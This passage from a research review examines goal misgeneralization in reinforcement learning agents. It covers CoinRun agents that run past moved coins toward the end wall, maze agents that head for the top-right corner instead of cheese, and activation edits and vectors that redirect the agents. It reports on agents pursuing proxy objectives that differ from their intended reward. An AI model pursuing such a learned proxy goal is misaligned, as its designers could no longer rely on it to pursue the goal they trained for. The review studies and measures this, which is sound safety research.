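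Pandev examined each agent at five points in training with two attribution methods. Grad-CAM uses gradients from a convolutional layer to make a coarse heat map of the screen. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward through the network to divide the output among the pixels, which gives a more detailed map. The Grad-CAM maps covered 37.6 percent of the screen for one of the curious agents, 31.5 percent for the PPO agent and 28.1 percent for the DQN agent. Pandev reports that the curious agent gradually focused on platform edges and collectible objects, while the DQN agent's maps stayed diffuse.

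These results are weak evidence about whether the agents sought coins. The coverage figures measure how much of the screen the maps highlight, not which objects, and Pandev did not isolate the coin's contribution. The agents also trained on only 10 levels for 1 million steps, far less than Hilton's main network. In Hilton's test, even networks trained on 100 levels had few interpretable features. An object might also have attracted the curious agents' attention because it was unfamiliar, not because it led to the coin.

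Lee Sharkey and several collaborators, including Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco, took another approach in *Saliency as causality*, an undated article labeled an unfinished draft. They wanted to explain whole sequences of actions. Ordinary attribution traces an output back to the current screen, but that screen depends partly on what the agent did earlier. Tracing those earlier causes with gradients would require calculating gradients through the game itself, which the game's code does not allow.

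The team therefore trained a second neural network to imitate CoinRun. They connected it to an agent whose weights they kept fixed, so that gradients could pass through the agent, the simulated game and earlier time steps. Unlike the two main CoinRun networks, this agent had a memory. *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a set of slides on the project by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, shows how they used the simulator to generate sequences in which the value estimate was high, low, rising or falling. Because the simulator had learned to produce realistic sequences, this could avoid the meaningless images that Hilton's team had obtained.

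In one of the draft's examples, the agent jumps over a buzzsaw at the twentieth time step. Both the buzzsaw on the screen and a buzzsaw direction in the agent's memory contributed to the jump. The team replaced the buzzsaw direction with the direction for boxes, which are safe to land on. According to the draft, the agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often after the swap. A similar swap involving chasms with and without an island to land on made it jump into chasms more often.

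Like Hilton's edits, these swaps test whether a feature affects behavior. But the draft gives no rates for either result, and it has notes to the team where the statistics and several figures should go. Its claims are therefore much weaker evidence than the buzzsaw edit, for which Hilton's team published counts from 10,000 levels.

The simulator also had flaws that matter for questions about the coin. The simulated game sometimes continued after the character had reached the coin, even though the team had made the task easier by using black backgrounds. The simulator always chose the agent's most probable action, so it could miss behavior the agent shows only sometimes. If it learned only from ordinary levels, it would have had no examples of what happens when the agent reaches the end wall and the coin is somewhere else.

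## Attribution and value estimates after the coin has moved

The network in which Hilton's team found a coin feature also typically ignores coins that are out of place. jbkjr and Langosco found this when they ran the published network on levels with moved coins, but they mention it only in a footnote and don't say how often it happened.

On ordinary levels, attribution to coins in this network had usually been positive. This could be consistent with the network's behavior if the value function still responded to a moved coin while the policy ignored it, or if both ignored it. Langosco's team investigated this first with Hilton's tools and later with simpler measurements on their own network.

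### Hilton's tools on moved-coin levels

In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco computed attribution to the value function on levels with moved coins and found that the coin generally no longer had any positive attribution. They didn't specify in their post which network they analyzed, but Jacob Hilton, who commented on the post, took it to be the published one.

jbkjr and Langosco also repeated their feature search on screens from the new levels. On ordinary levels, one direction had clearly picked out coins. On the new levels, coins turned up in several directions, some of which also contained buzzsaws or colored ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive. The network seemed sensitive to coins in some way, but its response seemed to depend on what was around them.

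Finally, they followed the value estimate through one run on a moved-coin level. It may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the character was about to reach the wall at the far right. They found this clearer than the attribution results, but it is only one run, and a small change near the coin could just as well come from a buzzsaw leaving the screen.

Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level. His objections concerned the evidence about the network's internals.

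The moved-coin levels differed from the training levels in more than the coin's position. The published network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the squares showing the character's speed. The coin direction had also responded strongly to one of those squares, so removing them changes that direction's activations even if every coin stays where it was. Running the network on Procgen levels with the coin in its usual place would show how much of the lost attribution was due to the missing squares.

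jbkjr and Langosco had also used the new levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attribution. This could hide a coin feature that still had some effect. Suppose the attribution to a coin falls from 2 points to 0.3, while the attribution to a buzzsaw stays at 2. The factorization keeps only a few directions and, in its usual form, chooses them to minimize the squared error. Leaving out the coin would once have added 4 to that error but now adds only 0.09, so the coin may lose its own direction. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring their attribution on the new ones.

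Even a real fall in attribution has two possible causes, which Hilton thought were probably both at work. Integrated gradients multiplies an activation by the average effect of each unit of that activation on the value estimate. The layers before the coin feature determine the activation, and the layers after it determine the effect. With made-up numbers, either change gives the same result:

| Situation | Coin activation | Average effect per unit | Attribution |
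|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in its usual place | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Moved coin, weaker detection | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moved coin, weaker use | 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The network may detect the coin less reliably away from the wall, or it may still detect the coin well but rely on it less when estimating value. Recording the activations of the original coin direction on moved coins would help to separate these two explanations.

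Hilton's last objection was to the patches used to label the directions. The patches show only the strongest examples for each direction, so most of them may show coins even if the direction gives coins little weight. Finding coins in the patches for several directions is therefore poor evidence that the network has several coin detectors.

In the reanalysis, attribution to coins mostly disappeared from the display on the new levels. The reanalysis doesn't show why, and it can't establish that one coin feature had split into several.

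### Screens with and without a coin

In their 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues measured the value estimate of their own residual network directly. They compared its average estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

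This comparison avoids most of Hilton's objections because it doesn't involve choosing directions or labeling patches. It also separates the coin from the end of the level, which is impossible in ordinary levels. If the network had added equal amounts for the coin and the wall, its estimate would have dropped when either was missing. If it had responded only to the two together, an end wall without a coin would have had little effect. The results fit a network that relies on the wall, or on something else about the end of the level.

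The team could still have missed a small response to the coin. Suppose they had divided the images among five stages, with 95 in each, and the estimates within a group had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The difference between two groups would then have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and a coin effect of less than about 3 points would usually be hard to distinguish from noise. In Hilton's network, the background shape mistaken for a coin raised the estimate by 3 points. Pairs of images that differed only in the coin would give a more sensitive test by holding the hazards and scenery constant.

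Langosco's team conclude that the value function misgeneralizes by assigning high value to the proxy. This is reasonable, but the clearer evidence is that the estimates are wrong as predictions of this agent's reward. The estimate is high at the end wall with no coin nearby, where the agent will probably get no reward. The average estimate also did not rise when a coin was just ahead in the middle of a level, although it should rise there even for an agent that ignores coins, because such an agent hits many of them by accident.

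### Maps of pixel gradients

To find out which parts of the screen raised the value estimate, Langosco and colleagues calculated the estimate's gradient with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the estimate would change if that pixel changed slightly. They averaged the gradients over the three color channels, divided each resulting map by its largest absolute value and blurred it.

The attribution maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, on both training and test levels. They occasionally highlighted coins, enemies and buzzsaws too. The signs of the attributions were often hard to understand. For example, buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value estimate. The team therefore considered only the size of the attributions. They concluded that the wall appeared more important than the coin, but the coin might still matter somewhat.

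Some of the difficulty may come from how the team made the maps. A network could recognize a yellow coin by its high red and green values and its low blue value. If the gradients at each of the coin's pixels were 0.6 in red, 0.3 in green and −0.9 in blue, their average would be zero, and the coin would vanish from the map even though the network was sensitive to its color. Blurring can also cancel positive and negative values in neighboring pixels. The team also scaled each map separately, so equally bright patches on two maps may represent effects of very different sizes.

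Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use attribution maps for reinforcement learning agents. They found that the explanations drawn from the maps were often subjective and impossible to falsify, and recommended testing these explanations by changing the environment. In CoinRun, the maps suggest that the wall matters more than the coin, but the comparison of 950 images is much better evidence for this.

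### A wall the agent can run through

An agent that runs right and an agent that heads for the wall both end up against a solid wall. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. If the policy had matched the value function, the agent should have stopped at the wall or returned after passing through it. An agent that only runs right should keep going.

The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and ran through it every time. In the typical episode that the team show, the value estimate peaked around the 35th time step, when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually is in training. The character kept running right even after the estimate had peaked.

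The team inferred that the value function had learned "move to the wall", while the policy had learned "move right", which they call a proxy of a proxy. This explains why they changed their description of the behavioral objective between 2021 and 2022.

The agent did not stop at the wall in any of 114 cases, so it probably stops there less than about 3 percent of the time. This is strong evidence about what the agent does when it reaches the wall, but slightly weaker evidence about what it was heading for. In training, touching the coin ended the episode at this point, so the agent never had to learn to stop. An agent that had learned to approach the wall might therefore overshoot it. Once past the wall, it would see images unlike any in its training, and it might not have learned to turn back. "Move right" is the simpler explanation because it accounts for the whole run without assuming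 a missing skill.

More training could have removed the mismatch. In its simplest form, PPO's comparison of an action's result with the value function's prediction is

advantage = reward + 0.999 × next estimate − current estimate.

Suppose the value estimate is 98 percent of the full reward at the wall and 60 percent beyond it. Running through the wall gives no reward, so the advantage is 0 + 0.999 × 0.60 − 0.98, or about −0.38, and PPO would make the action less probable. But the agent had finished training before it met a permeable wall, so the value estimate could no longer affect its actions. On ordinary levels, moving right had brought the agent closer to the reward until the episode ended, so the policy and the value function had never conflicted.

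### Why the two outputs can use different information

In Langosco's network, the policy and the value function each have their own layers on top of the shared convolutional ones. In Hilton's, they share every layer before the final one, which turns the same 512 numbers into one value estimate and nine action scores. Even with this much sharing, a feature can affect only the value.

The probability of an action depends on how its score compares with the others:

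*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).

If a coin feature adds 1 to all nine action scores, the numerator and denominator of the softmax grow by the same factor, so every action's probability stays the same. The feature can still raise the value estimate by any amount. The policy would also stay unchanged if the feature added nothing to any score.

Training can produce such features because predicting reward and choosing actions require different information. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) illustrate this in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* with two levels of Ninja, another Procgen game. The levels begin almost identically, and the correct action in both is to move right, but their agent needs 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. With a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.999 per step, the starting positions are worth about 9.76 and 9.51. To predict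 this difference, the value function has to distinguish the levels, for example by background color, which the policy does not need.

CoinRun has a similar asymmetry. Seeing the end wall helps the value function because it shows that the reward is near. The policy doesn't need to see the wall if going right and avoiding hazards is always enough.

Later work measured how far the two kinds of information diverge. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on Procgen games with either shared or separate networks for the policy and the value function. They then estimated how much information each network's internal features carried about several things. The figures show the change when the networks were separate:

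| Information about | Policy features | Value features |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level it is | −20% | +35% |
| The reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two screens | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two screens came one after the other | −96% | +324% |

When the policy and value function had separate features, the value features carried more information about the particular level, and the policy features carried more about actions. Garcin and colleagues argue that one shared set of features generally can't be ideal for both tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem in shared networks. If the value function's error dominates training, the features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy.

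In both main CoinRun networks, the policy and value outputs share convolutional layers, so Garcin's percentages do not apply directly to these networks. The percentages do make it less surprising that a feature in the shared layers could matter much more to one output than to the other.

### What value attribution can miss

Attribution to the value function can credit a feature that has no influence on behavior. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives a small example. Shapley values attribute a prediction to features by averaging how much the prediction changes when each feature becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known.

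Their agent moves in a grid with two columns and two rows below the goal. Going north is best in every square, and it is worth 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper. When the agent's position is unknown, the predicted return is the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, whether or not the column is known. The row therefore gets an attribution of −0.5, although the agent would go north from either row.

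Attribution to the value estimate can also miss features the agent relies on. In a tic-tac-toe example, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value estimate is always zero. Every square therefore gets zero attribution, including the two whose opposing marks show the agent where it has to block.

Hilton's team used a different attribution method, but the problem comes from analyzing the value function's output instead of the policy's. A moved coin could therefore stop receiving attribution for the value estimate and still affect the policy. The agents' behavior is better evidence that the policy largely ignores coins, especially when comparing runs with visible and invisible coins.

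A summary can easily lose this distinction. In a comment on the 2021 post, Rohin Shah drafted a newsletter item saying that Hilton's tools had shown both the policy and the value function attending much more to the right wall than to the coin. The post reported attribution only for the value function and based its conclusion about the policy on the agent's behavior. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that explanations of reinforcement learning agents often blur such differences. They recommend explaining an agent's behavior, the results of that behavior and the agent's predictions separately.

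A direct test of the policy would compare pairs of screens that differ only in the coin. If placing a coin to the left of the character raised the probability of moving left from 2 to 20 percent, the policy would be responding to the coin even if the value estimate stayed the same. If the action probabilities stayed the same for coins in many positions, that would be good evidence that the policy ignored the coin.

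### Combining results from two networks

Agents with either network ran past moved coins, as did the agents that Shah and colleagues trained. The failure therefore doesn't depend on one network design or one version of the game.

The internal measurements are harder to combine because they come from different networks. The coin feature comes from the five-layer network, and the comparison of 950 images and the permeable-wall test come from the residual one. No single CoinRun network has been shown to recognize the coin, attach value mainly to the wall and go right out of habit.

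The results are consistent with each other. Hilton and colleagues found positive attribution to coins on ordinary levels, where two networks can divide the value estimate differently between the coin and the wall and still predict reward equally well. One network of each kind is also a small sample, since even the random seed can change what a network learns.

The 2021 reanalysis comes closest to connecting the studies because it applied Hilton's method to moved coins, but it has the weaknesses that Hilton pointed out. Since the five-layer network's weights are public, researchers could give it the same tests as the residual network. If a coin away from the wall raised the five-layer network's value estimate while the agent ran past it, the network would have kept a response to coins that its behavior did not reveal. If the coin did not change the estimate, the positive attribution on ordinary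 levels probably depended on the coin's usual surroundings.

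## When a maze agent goes to the cheese, and which activations matter

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied both the behavior and the internals of a single maze network, whereas the CoinRun evidence is split between two networks. They recorded where the agent went when the cheese was out of place, then changed its activations to find out which ones affected its route.

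Langosco's team had trained 15 maze networks, varying the region where the cheese could appear. Mini's team mainly studied the one trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. This network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory.

### The decision square

The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, and there is only one direct route from there to any other square. The routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner usually start out the same, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. Until the agent reaches that square, its moves are the same whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner. If the cheese lies on the route to the corner, the maze has no decision square.

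The team sampled 10,000 mazes and ran the agent once in each. They discarded mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese in the 5 by 5 training region, where it was probably only a few steps from the decision square. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time.

This selection removes most of the accidental successes that make CoinRun's coin rates hard to interpret. An agent that always went straight to the corner would get no cheese in these mazes, so the cheese must have affected this agent's route in many of them.

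### Does the agent ignore the cheese?

Langosco's team reported that the agent in the original corner test ignored the cheese, but they had trained it with the cheese always in the corner square. The agent trained with cheese in the 5 by 5 region also had to find the cheese after getting near the corner, so its training rewarded some attention to cheese.

Alex Turner, who supervised Mini's project, compared several of the 15 networks in a forum post in March 2023. The agent trained with cheese only in the corner square never went out of its way for cheese. The original summary is therefore right about that agent but wrong about the one trained with cheese in a wider region.

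The figure of 71.4 percent also depends on the size of the mazes, which varies up to 25 by 25 squares. In a small maze, the cheese is never far from the agent or the corner. Another forum post, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (July 2023), reports tests of the same agent with the cheese always in the bottom-right corner. The agent found the cheese about 40 percent of the time in 15 by 15 mazes, but its success rate was extremely low in 25 by 25 mazes.

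In the other 28.6 percent of Mini's mazes, the agent sometimes reached neither the cheese nor the top-right corner, and in some mazes it settled in a dead end below the corner. "Go to the top-right corner" therefore only approximately describes what the agent does when it does not go to the cheese.

### Predicting the choice

Mini and colleagues tested whether features of a maze could predict if the agent would reach the cheese. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and checked the predictions on mazes they had held back. Three distances proved the most reliable:

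- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three distances was larger. Together, the distances predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always predicting that it would. Using them therefore eliminated a little over a third of the errors.

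The number of steps to the cheese is the least surprising influence on whether the agent goes there, because later rewards count for less in training and a longer route gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. Mini's team also lengthened the route to the cheese in one maze without changing the straight-line distances, and the agent became far less likely to go for it.

Straight-line closeness between the decision square and the cheese helped to predict the outcome even after the team controlled for the number of steps. This effect is harder to explain, because discounting depends on steps and the agent can't walk through walls, so cheese two squares away behind a wall may be 30 steps away. The team concluded that seeing cheese nearby makes the agent more likely to pursue it.

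The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese are closely correlated (0.886), and leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 percent. In a comment on the project's first forum post, also from March 2023, the team reported that the straight-line distance did not predict the outcome in some analyses of a second set of 10,000 runs. They also repeated the regression for 13 of Langosco's networks, using about 550 mazes for each. The effect was zero in three networks and slightly reversed in a fourth.

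The effect of the cheese's distance from the corner is much better supported. It had the same sign in all 13 networks, and leaving it out lowered the accuracy to 75.9 percent. In the forum post's example, the agent took a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another maze it would not take a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. This fits the agent's training, which rewarded it for approaching cheese only in the top right.

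Mini and colleagues describe the agent as pursuing several context-dependent goals. The regression supports the dependence on context, since random choices would be harder to predict. It does not show that the network contains separate goals, because a single rule that gives cheese more weight near the corner could produce the same choices.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze, the positive activations in 11 of these channels moved with it.

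A channel's activations might track the cheese's position without affecting what the agent does. To test for an effect, the team ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations of these 11 channels with their values from another maze. If the channels mainly carry information about the cheese's position to later layers, the replacement should change the agent's behavior only when the cheese is in a different position in the other maze.

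In 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40 percent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed that action in 11 percent of cases. The difference is good evidence that later layers use the cheese's location. The 11 percent suggests that the channels also carry other information that affects the agent's moves.

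Mini's team ran a further check with 11 channels chosen at random from the rest of the layer. This time they measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location changed, but the difference was smaller than the team had expected. Averaging over the whole maze probably explains part of this, because most squares are in corridors, where the agent has little reason to change direction regardless of where the cheese is. The cheese's location should matter most at the decision square.

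Replacing the activations didn't always send the agent to where the cheese was in the other maze. The agent tended to go there if that location was near the top right, but if it was in the bottom right, the agent usually headed for the top right instead, much as it often does when real cheese is far from the top-right corner.

### Moving a single activation

Mini and colleagues also tried to redirect the agent without using a second maze. They chose channel 55, one of the 11, and set a single activation in its grid to +5.5, leaving the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the altered activation, even if this meant ignoring the real cheese.

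To measure how well this worked, the team removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. For each target, they multiplied the probabilities of the actions along the direct route and took the *t*th root, where *t* is the number of steps:

score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*).

For a three-step route with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, the product is 0.27 and the score, its cube root, is about 0.65. Taking the root prevents long routes from scoring lower merely because they have more steps.

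In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. On a 20-step route, the higher score corresponds to about four times the probability of taking the direct route as the lower one.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also use the cheese's location in ways that the 11 channels don't account for. Similarly, Hilton's team found that removing the buzzsaw feature in CoinRun only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws.

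The edits were also less effective for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. They could strengthen the agent's attraction to a place, but its tendency to go up and right still limited where it would go.

One commenter on the forum post asked why the team called channel 55 part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is counts as changing the motivation, because any motivation must consist of simpler computations like this one. Grietzer added that different channels seemed to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

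The experiments don't settle this disagreement, because changing a cheese-seeking agent's information about the cheese would redirect it, and so would changing its target directly. The experiments do show that the network locates the cheese and that this information helps determine the agent's moves.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a related experiment on a maze agent that pursues several kinds of object. The activation patterns for four objects were almost identical in shape but differed in strength. Adding the same constant to all the activations completely changed which object the agent went to. In that network, signal strength seems to influence which target the agent chooses.

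### Adding and subtracting vectors

The team's other method changed a whole layer at once. They ran the network on two images of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, with the agent at its starting square in both. The difference between the two sets of activations is the "cheese vector":

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese.

They then added a multiple α of this vector to the activations at every step of the agent's run:

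new activations = original activations + α × cheese vector.

With α = −1, the result at the starting square is exactly what the network would compute without the cheese. This is no longer guaranteed once the agent moves, because the activations also depend on its position, so it was unclear whether a vector calculated at the start would work in the rest of the maze.

In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector greatly reduced the probability that the agent would step toward the cheese at the decision square. Using random numbers of a similar size instead made the agent's behavior somewhat incoherent, so general damage to the network does not explain the result.

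Turner obtained a "top-right vector" in a similar way, using one image of the original maze and one of the same maze with an extra passage that let the agent get closer to the extreme top-right corner of the grid. Grietzer had noticed that the agent was more attracted to the top right in mazes with this kind of passage. Adding the difference in activations between the two images made the agent more likely to go to the corner, including in some mazes where it would otherwise have stopped in a dead end below the corner.

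Each vector worked in only one direction:

| Change | Effect at the decision square |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much lower probability of going toward the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect |
| Add the top-right vector | Higher probability of going toward the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No reduction in going toward the corner |

Grietzer suggested that subtracting the cheese vector may hide cheese at a particular location, while adding it gives the network information it already has. In support of this, the vector still worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of that location, but not if it was farther away. In many mazes, subtracting the vector also had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image. There were exceptions, so subtracting the vector must do more than hide the cheese.

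A similar explanation might apply to the top-right vector, which represents the effect of an extra passage. An ordinary maze has no such passage, so there may be little of this signal to subtract. Mini and colleagues instead suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that adding the vector raises it. If so, subtracting the vector should lower the priority, and it is unclear why it doesn't. Turner had no explanation for either asymmetry.

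The asymmetry may not be a general property of these networks. In the network trained with a 6 by 6 region, Turner found a maze where adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking. Subtracting the vector reduced cheese-seeking in every network that ever went out of its way for cheese, though the effect was ambiguous in the one trained with a 2 by 2 region.

Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. The two influences on the agent's route are therefore separate enough that changing one doesn't cancel a change to the other.

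### A signal to go up

The eleven channels show that the network can locate the cheese even when the agent doesn't go to it, but they don't explain why the agent goes to the corner instead. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* looks for an explanation in the last convolutional layer, which is much closer to the agent's choice of action.

The study compares two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the route to the cheese goes up in one and right in the other. Channel 121's activations added up to about 35 when the route went up, and to 10 or less when it went in another direction.

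The next test used 25 by 25 mazes in which the agent was at a decision square and the channel's total was above 30. There were 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the training region and 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere:

| | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Up leads to the cheese | 99.5% | 39.1% |
| Up leads to the corner | 0.5% | 60.9% |
| The agent goes up | 99.7% | 95.1% |

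In mazes like those from training, a strong signal in channel 121 almost always pointed to the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere, the signal pointed to the corner more often than to the cheese, but the agent still went up. The comparison is not perfectly controlled because decision squares in the mazes like those from training are closer to both the cheese and the corner.

A correlation like this doesn't show that the channel makes the agent go up, so the study set channel 121 to zero and ran the agent in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52.3 percent of them, up from 40.1 percent before the change. In 15.7 percent of mazes only the altered agent found it, and in 3.5 percent only the original one did.

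This is good evidence that the channel pushes the agent upward, but weaker evidence that it causes goal misgeneralization. Going up is usually a mistake when the cheese is at the bottom, so weakening any signal to go up might have helped in these mazes. The same change could have hurt if the cheese had been in the top left. The altered agent also still missed the cheese in nearly half of the mazes.

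Other channels in the layer favor other directions. Channel 73 behaves much like channel 121, but for moves to the right. The study proposes that the final layers add up many such signals and that the agent goes to the cheese or the corner depending on which total is larger. If so, the agent can go to the corner even when the network still represents the cheese's location.

### Finding the cheese in other layers

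Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used attribution maps and pictures of activations to examine a maze network from Langosco's team. In one maze without cheese, the agent went up with a probability of more than 80 percent. It could have preferred either going up or going to the corner, so they built a maze where the path to the corner led left. In that maze, the agent went left with a probability of 96 percent.

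Trim and Grayston also put the cheese in the bottom left. The attribution map highlighted the top right corner strongly and the cheese only slightly, and the agent went right with a probability of 69 percent. In another maze, the area near the cheese was prominent on the map, but the agent first moved away from it. They wondered whether the corner was an intermediate goal on the way to the cheese, but when they started the agent in the corner, its probability of moving left, toward the cheese, was less than 10 percent. These are single, hand-picked mazes, so they illustrate the agent's attraction to the corner but do not show how common each behavior is.

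Trim and Grayston found no channel in an early layer that responded only to the cheese, and suggested goal misgeneralization as one possible reason. But information about the cheese can be spread over several channels. When Trim and Grayston grouped the first layer's activations by their values across all channels, they could identify the cheese.

*Exploring shard-like behavior*, a forum post from September 2024, reports a more systematic search of the network that Mini's team had studied. It used probes, which are simple models, to predict from a layer's activations whether a maze with no internal walls contained cheese. The probes were perfectly accurate in most layers and 90 percent accurate at the policy output. In the layer where Mini's team had found the 11 channels, a single activation was enough for high accuracy.

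Success in the early layers is unsurprising, since the cheese is visible in the image. The later layers still contained this information when the agent was far from the cheese, which is more informative. At that distance the cheese had little effect on the agent's moves, though it had a strong effect nearby. Its effect on the later layers also fell sharply once the agent was about four squares away diagonally. Empty mazes are unlike anything in the agent's training, so the exact range may not apply to ordinary mazes.

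If an agent goes past an object in a relocation test, its network may still represent the object and use that information in other situations. Mini's agent went to the cheese in some mazes but not in others, and altering activations that tracked the cheese changed its choice.

### Would the same be true of the coin?

No one appears to have published an equivalent study of the coin in CoinRun. Pandev examined CoinRun agents in 2025 but did not replace activations to see how the coin affected their moves. The activation swaps in the unfinished draft on CoinRun concerned buzzsaws and chasms.

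Trinh and colleagues came closest. Besides the controllers they trained on moved-coin levels, they used an anomaly detector that learned the usual activations of the agent's second-to-last layer in ordinary levels. The agent asked for help when the detector found something unusual. They expected it to ask when a coin appeared in the middle of a level, but found no correlation between the two.

Probes could still detect cheese this late in the maze network, so the CoinRun agent may represent its coin less well. But the two methods are not equally sensitive, because a probe is trained to find a particular object, while an anomaly detector responds to anything unusual and may miss a small change. A probe trained to detect coins in each layer of the CoinRun agent would be a fairer comparison.

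The maze results can't fill this gap. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent with the coin always in one place, so it most resembles the maze agent whose cheese was always in the corner square. Turner's comparison doesn't show whether any of that maze agent's channels still tracked the cheese.

The cheese vector would also be harder to adapt to CoinRun. The cheese stays in the same part of the image throughout a run, so a vector calculated at the start can keep hiding it. CoinRun's view moves with the character, so the coin's position in the image changes at almost every step. Researchers would have to either recalculate the vector as the character moves or remove a coin feature everywhere on the screen, as Hilton's team did for buzzsaws.

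## What moving an object can and cannot identify

When an agent runs past a moved coin, the run is evidence about its objective, but its strength depends on what else could have produced the same run. Langosco and colleagues express the inference with Bayes' rule:

η(*R* | *τ*) ∝ *p*(*τ* | *R*) × η(*R*).

*R* is a candidate objective, written as a reward function, and *τ* is the path the agent took. η(*R*) is the candidate's probability before the run, and *p*(*τ* | *R*) is the probability that an agent pursuing *R* would take path *τ*. Multiplying η(*R*) by *p*(*τ* | *R*) for each candidate, then scaling the products so they add up to 1, gives the candidates' probabilities after the run.

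### Three candidate objectives

Suppose a CoinRun agent's goal is to reach the coin, move right or reach the end wall, and we initially consider these three candidates equally likely. The table shows three successive runs, with all numbers invented for illustration. Each cell gives the probability of the run if the agent has that goal, followed by the probability of that goal after the run.

| What the agent does | Seeks the coin | Moves right | Heads for the wall |
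|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary level: reaches the end and touches the coin | 0.90 → 33.3% | 0.90 → 33.3% | 0.90 → 33.3% |
| Moved coin: passes the coin and reaches the wall | 0.05 → 4.0% | 0.60 → 48.0% | 0.60 → 48.0% |
| Permeable wall, no coin in view: runs through the wall | 0.50 → 3.8% | 0.95 → 87.0% | 0.10 → 9.2% |

The run on the ordinary level doesn't change the probabilities of the three candidate goals because it is equally likely under each. The run with the moved coin is evidence only against seeking the coin. The probabilities of the other two goals rise because the total must be 1, but the odds between them stay even. Distinguishing them requires a level where they predict different behavior, such as one with a permeable wall, which Langosco's agent always ran through.

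Touching a moved coin is weaker evidence for coin-seeking than missing one is against it. If a coin-seeking agent touches the coin in 85 percent of these levels and the other two agents touch it by accident in 30 percent, one touch nearly triples the odds of coin-seeking against either alternative, while one miss divides those odds by about 4.7.

*p*(*τ* | *R*) is hard to determine in practice. Langosco and colleagues mention a common choice, which is to make a path's probability proportional to exp(*R*(*τ*)), where *R*(*τ*) is the path's total reward. A path that earns 1 point more than another is then about 2.7 times as probable, and one that earns 10 points more is about 22,000 times as probable. Valuing the coin at 10 points instead of 1 would not change how a perfect coin-seeker plays, but it would greatly change how strongly a missed coin counts as evidence against coin-seeking. The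 alternative is to train agents on each candidate reward and record their paths, but the team considers the resulting distribution intractable to compute exactly.

The answer also depends on which candidates are on the list. An agent that moves right but swerves toward nearby coins isn't on it, so that candidate's probability stays at zero whatever the agent being tested does.

### Goals and fixed rules

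Bayes' rule can compare objectives, but it also has to allow for an agent that has no objective. Langosco's formal definition of goal misgeneralization takes its solution from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. They compare the goal-directed ("agent") and fixed-rule ("device") explanations of a path. If the two start out equally probable, then

*P*(agent | path) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d),

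where *M*_g and *M*_d are the path's average probabilities over the candidate goals and the candidate rules, weighted by their priors.

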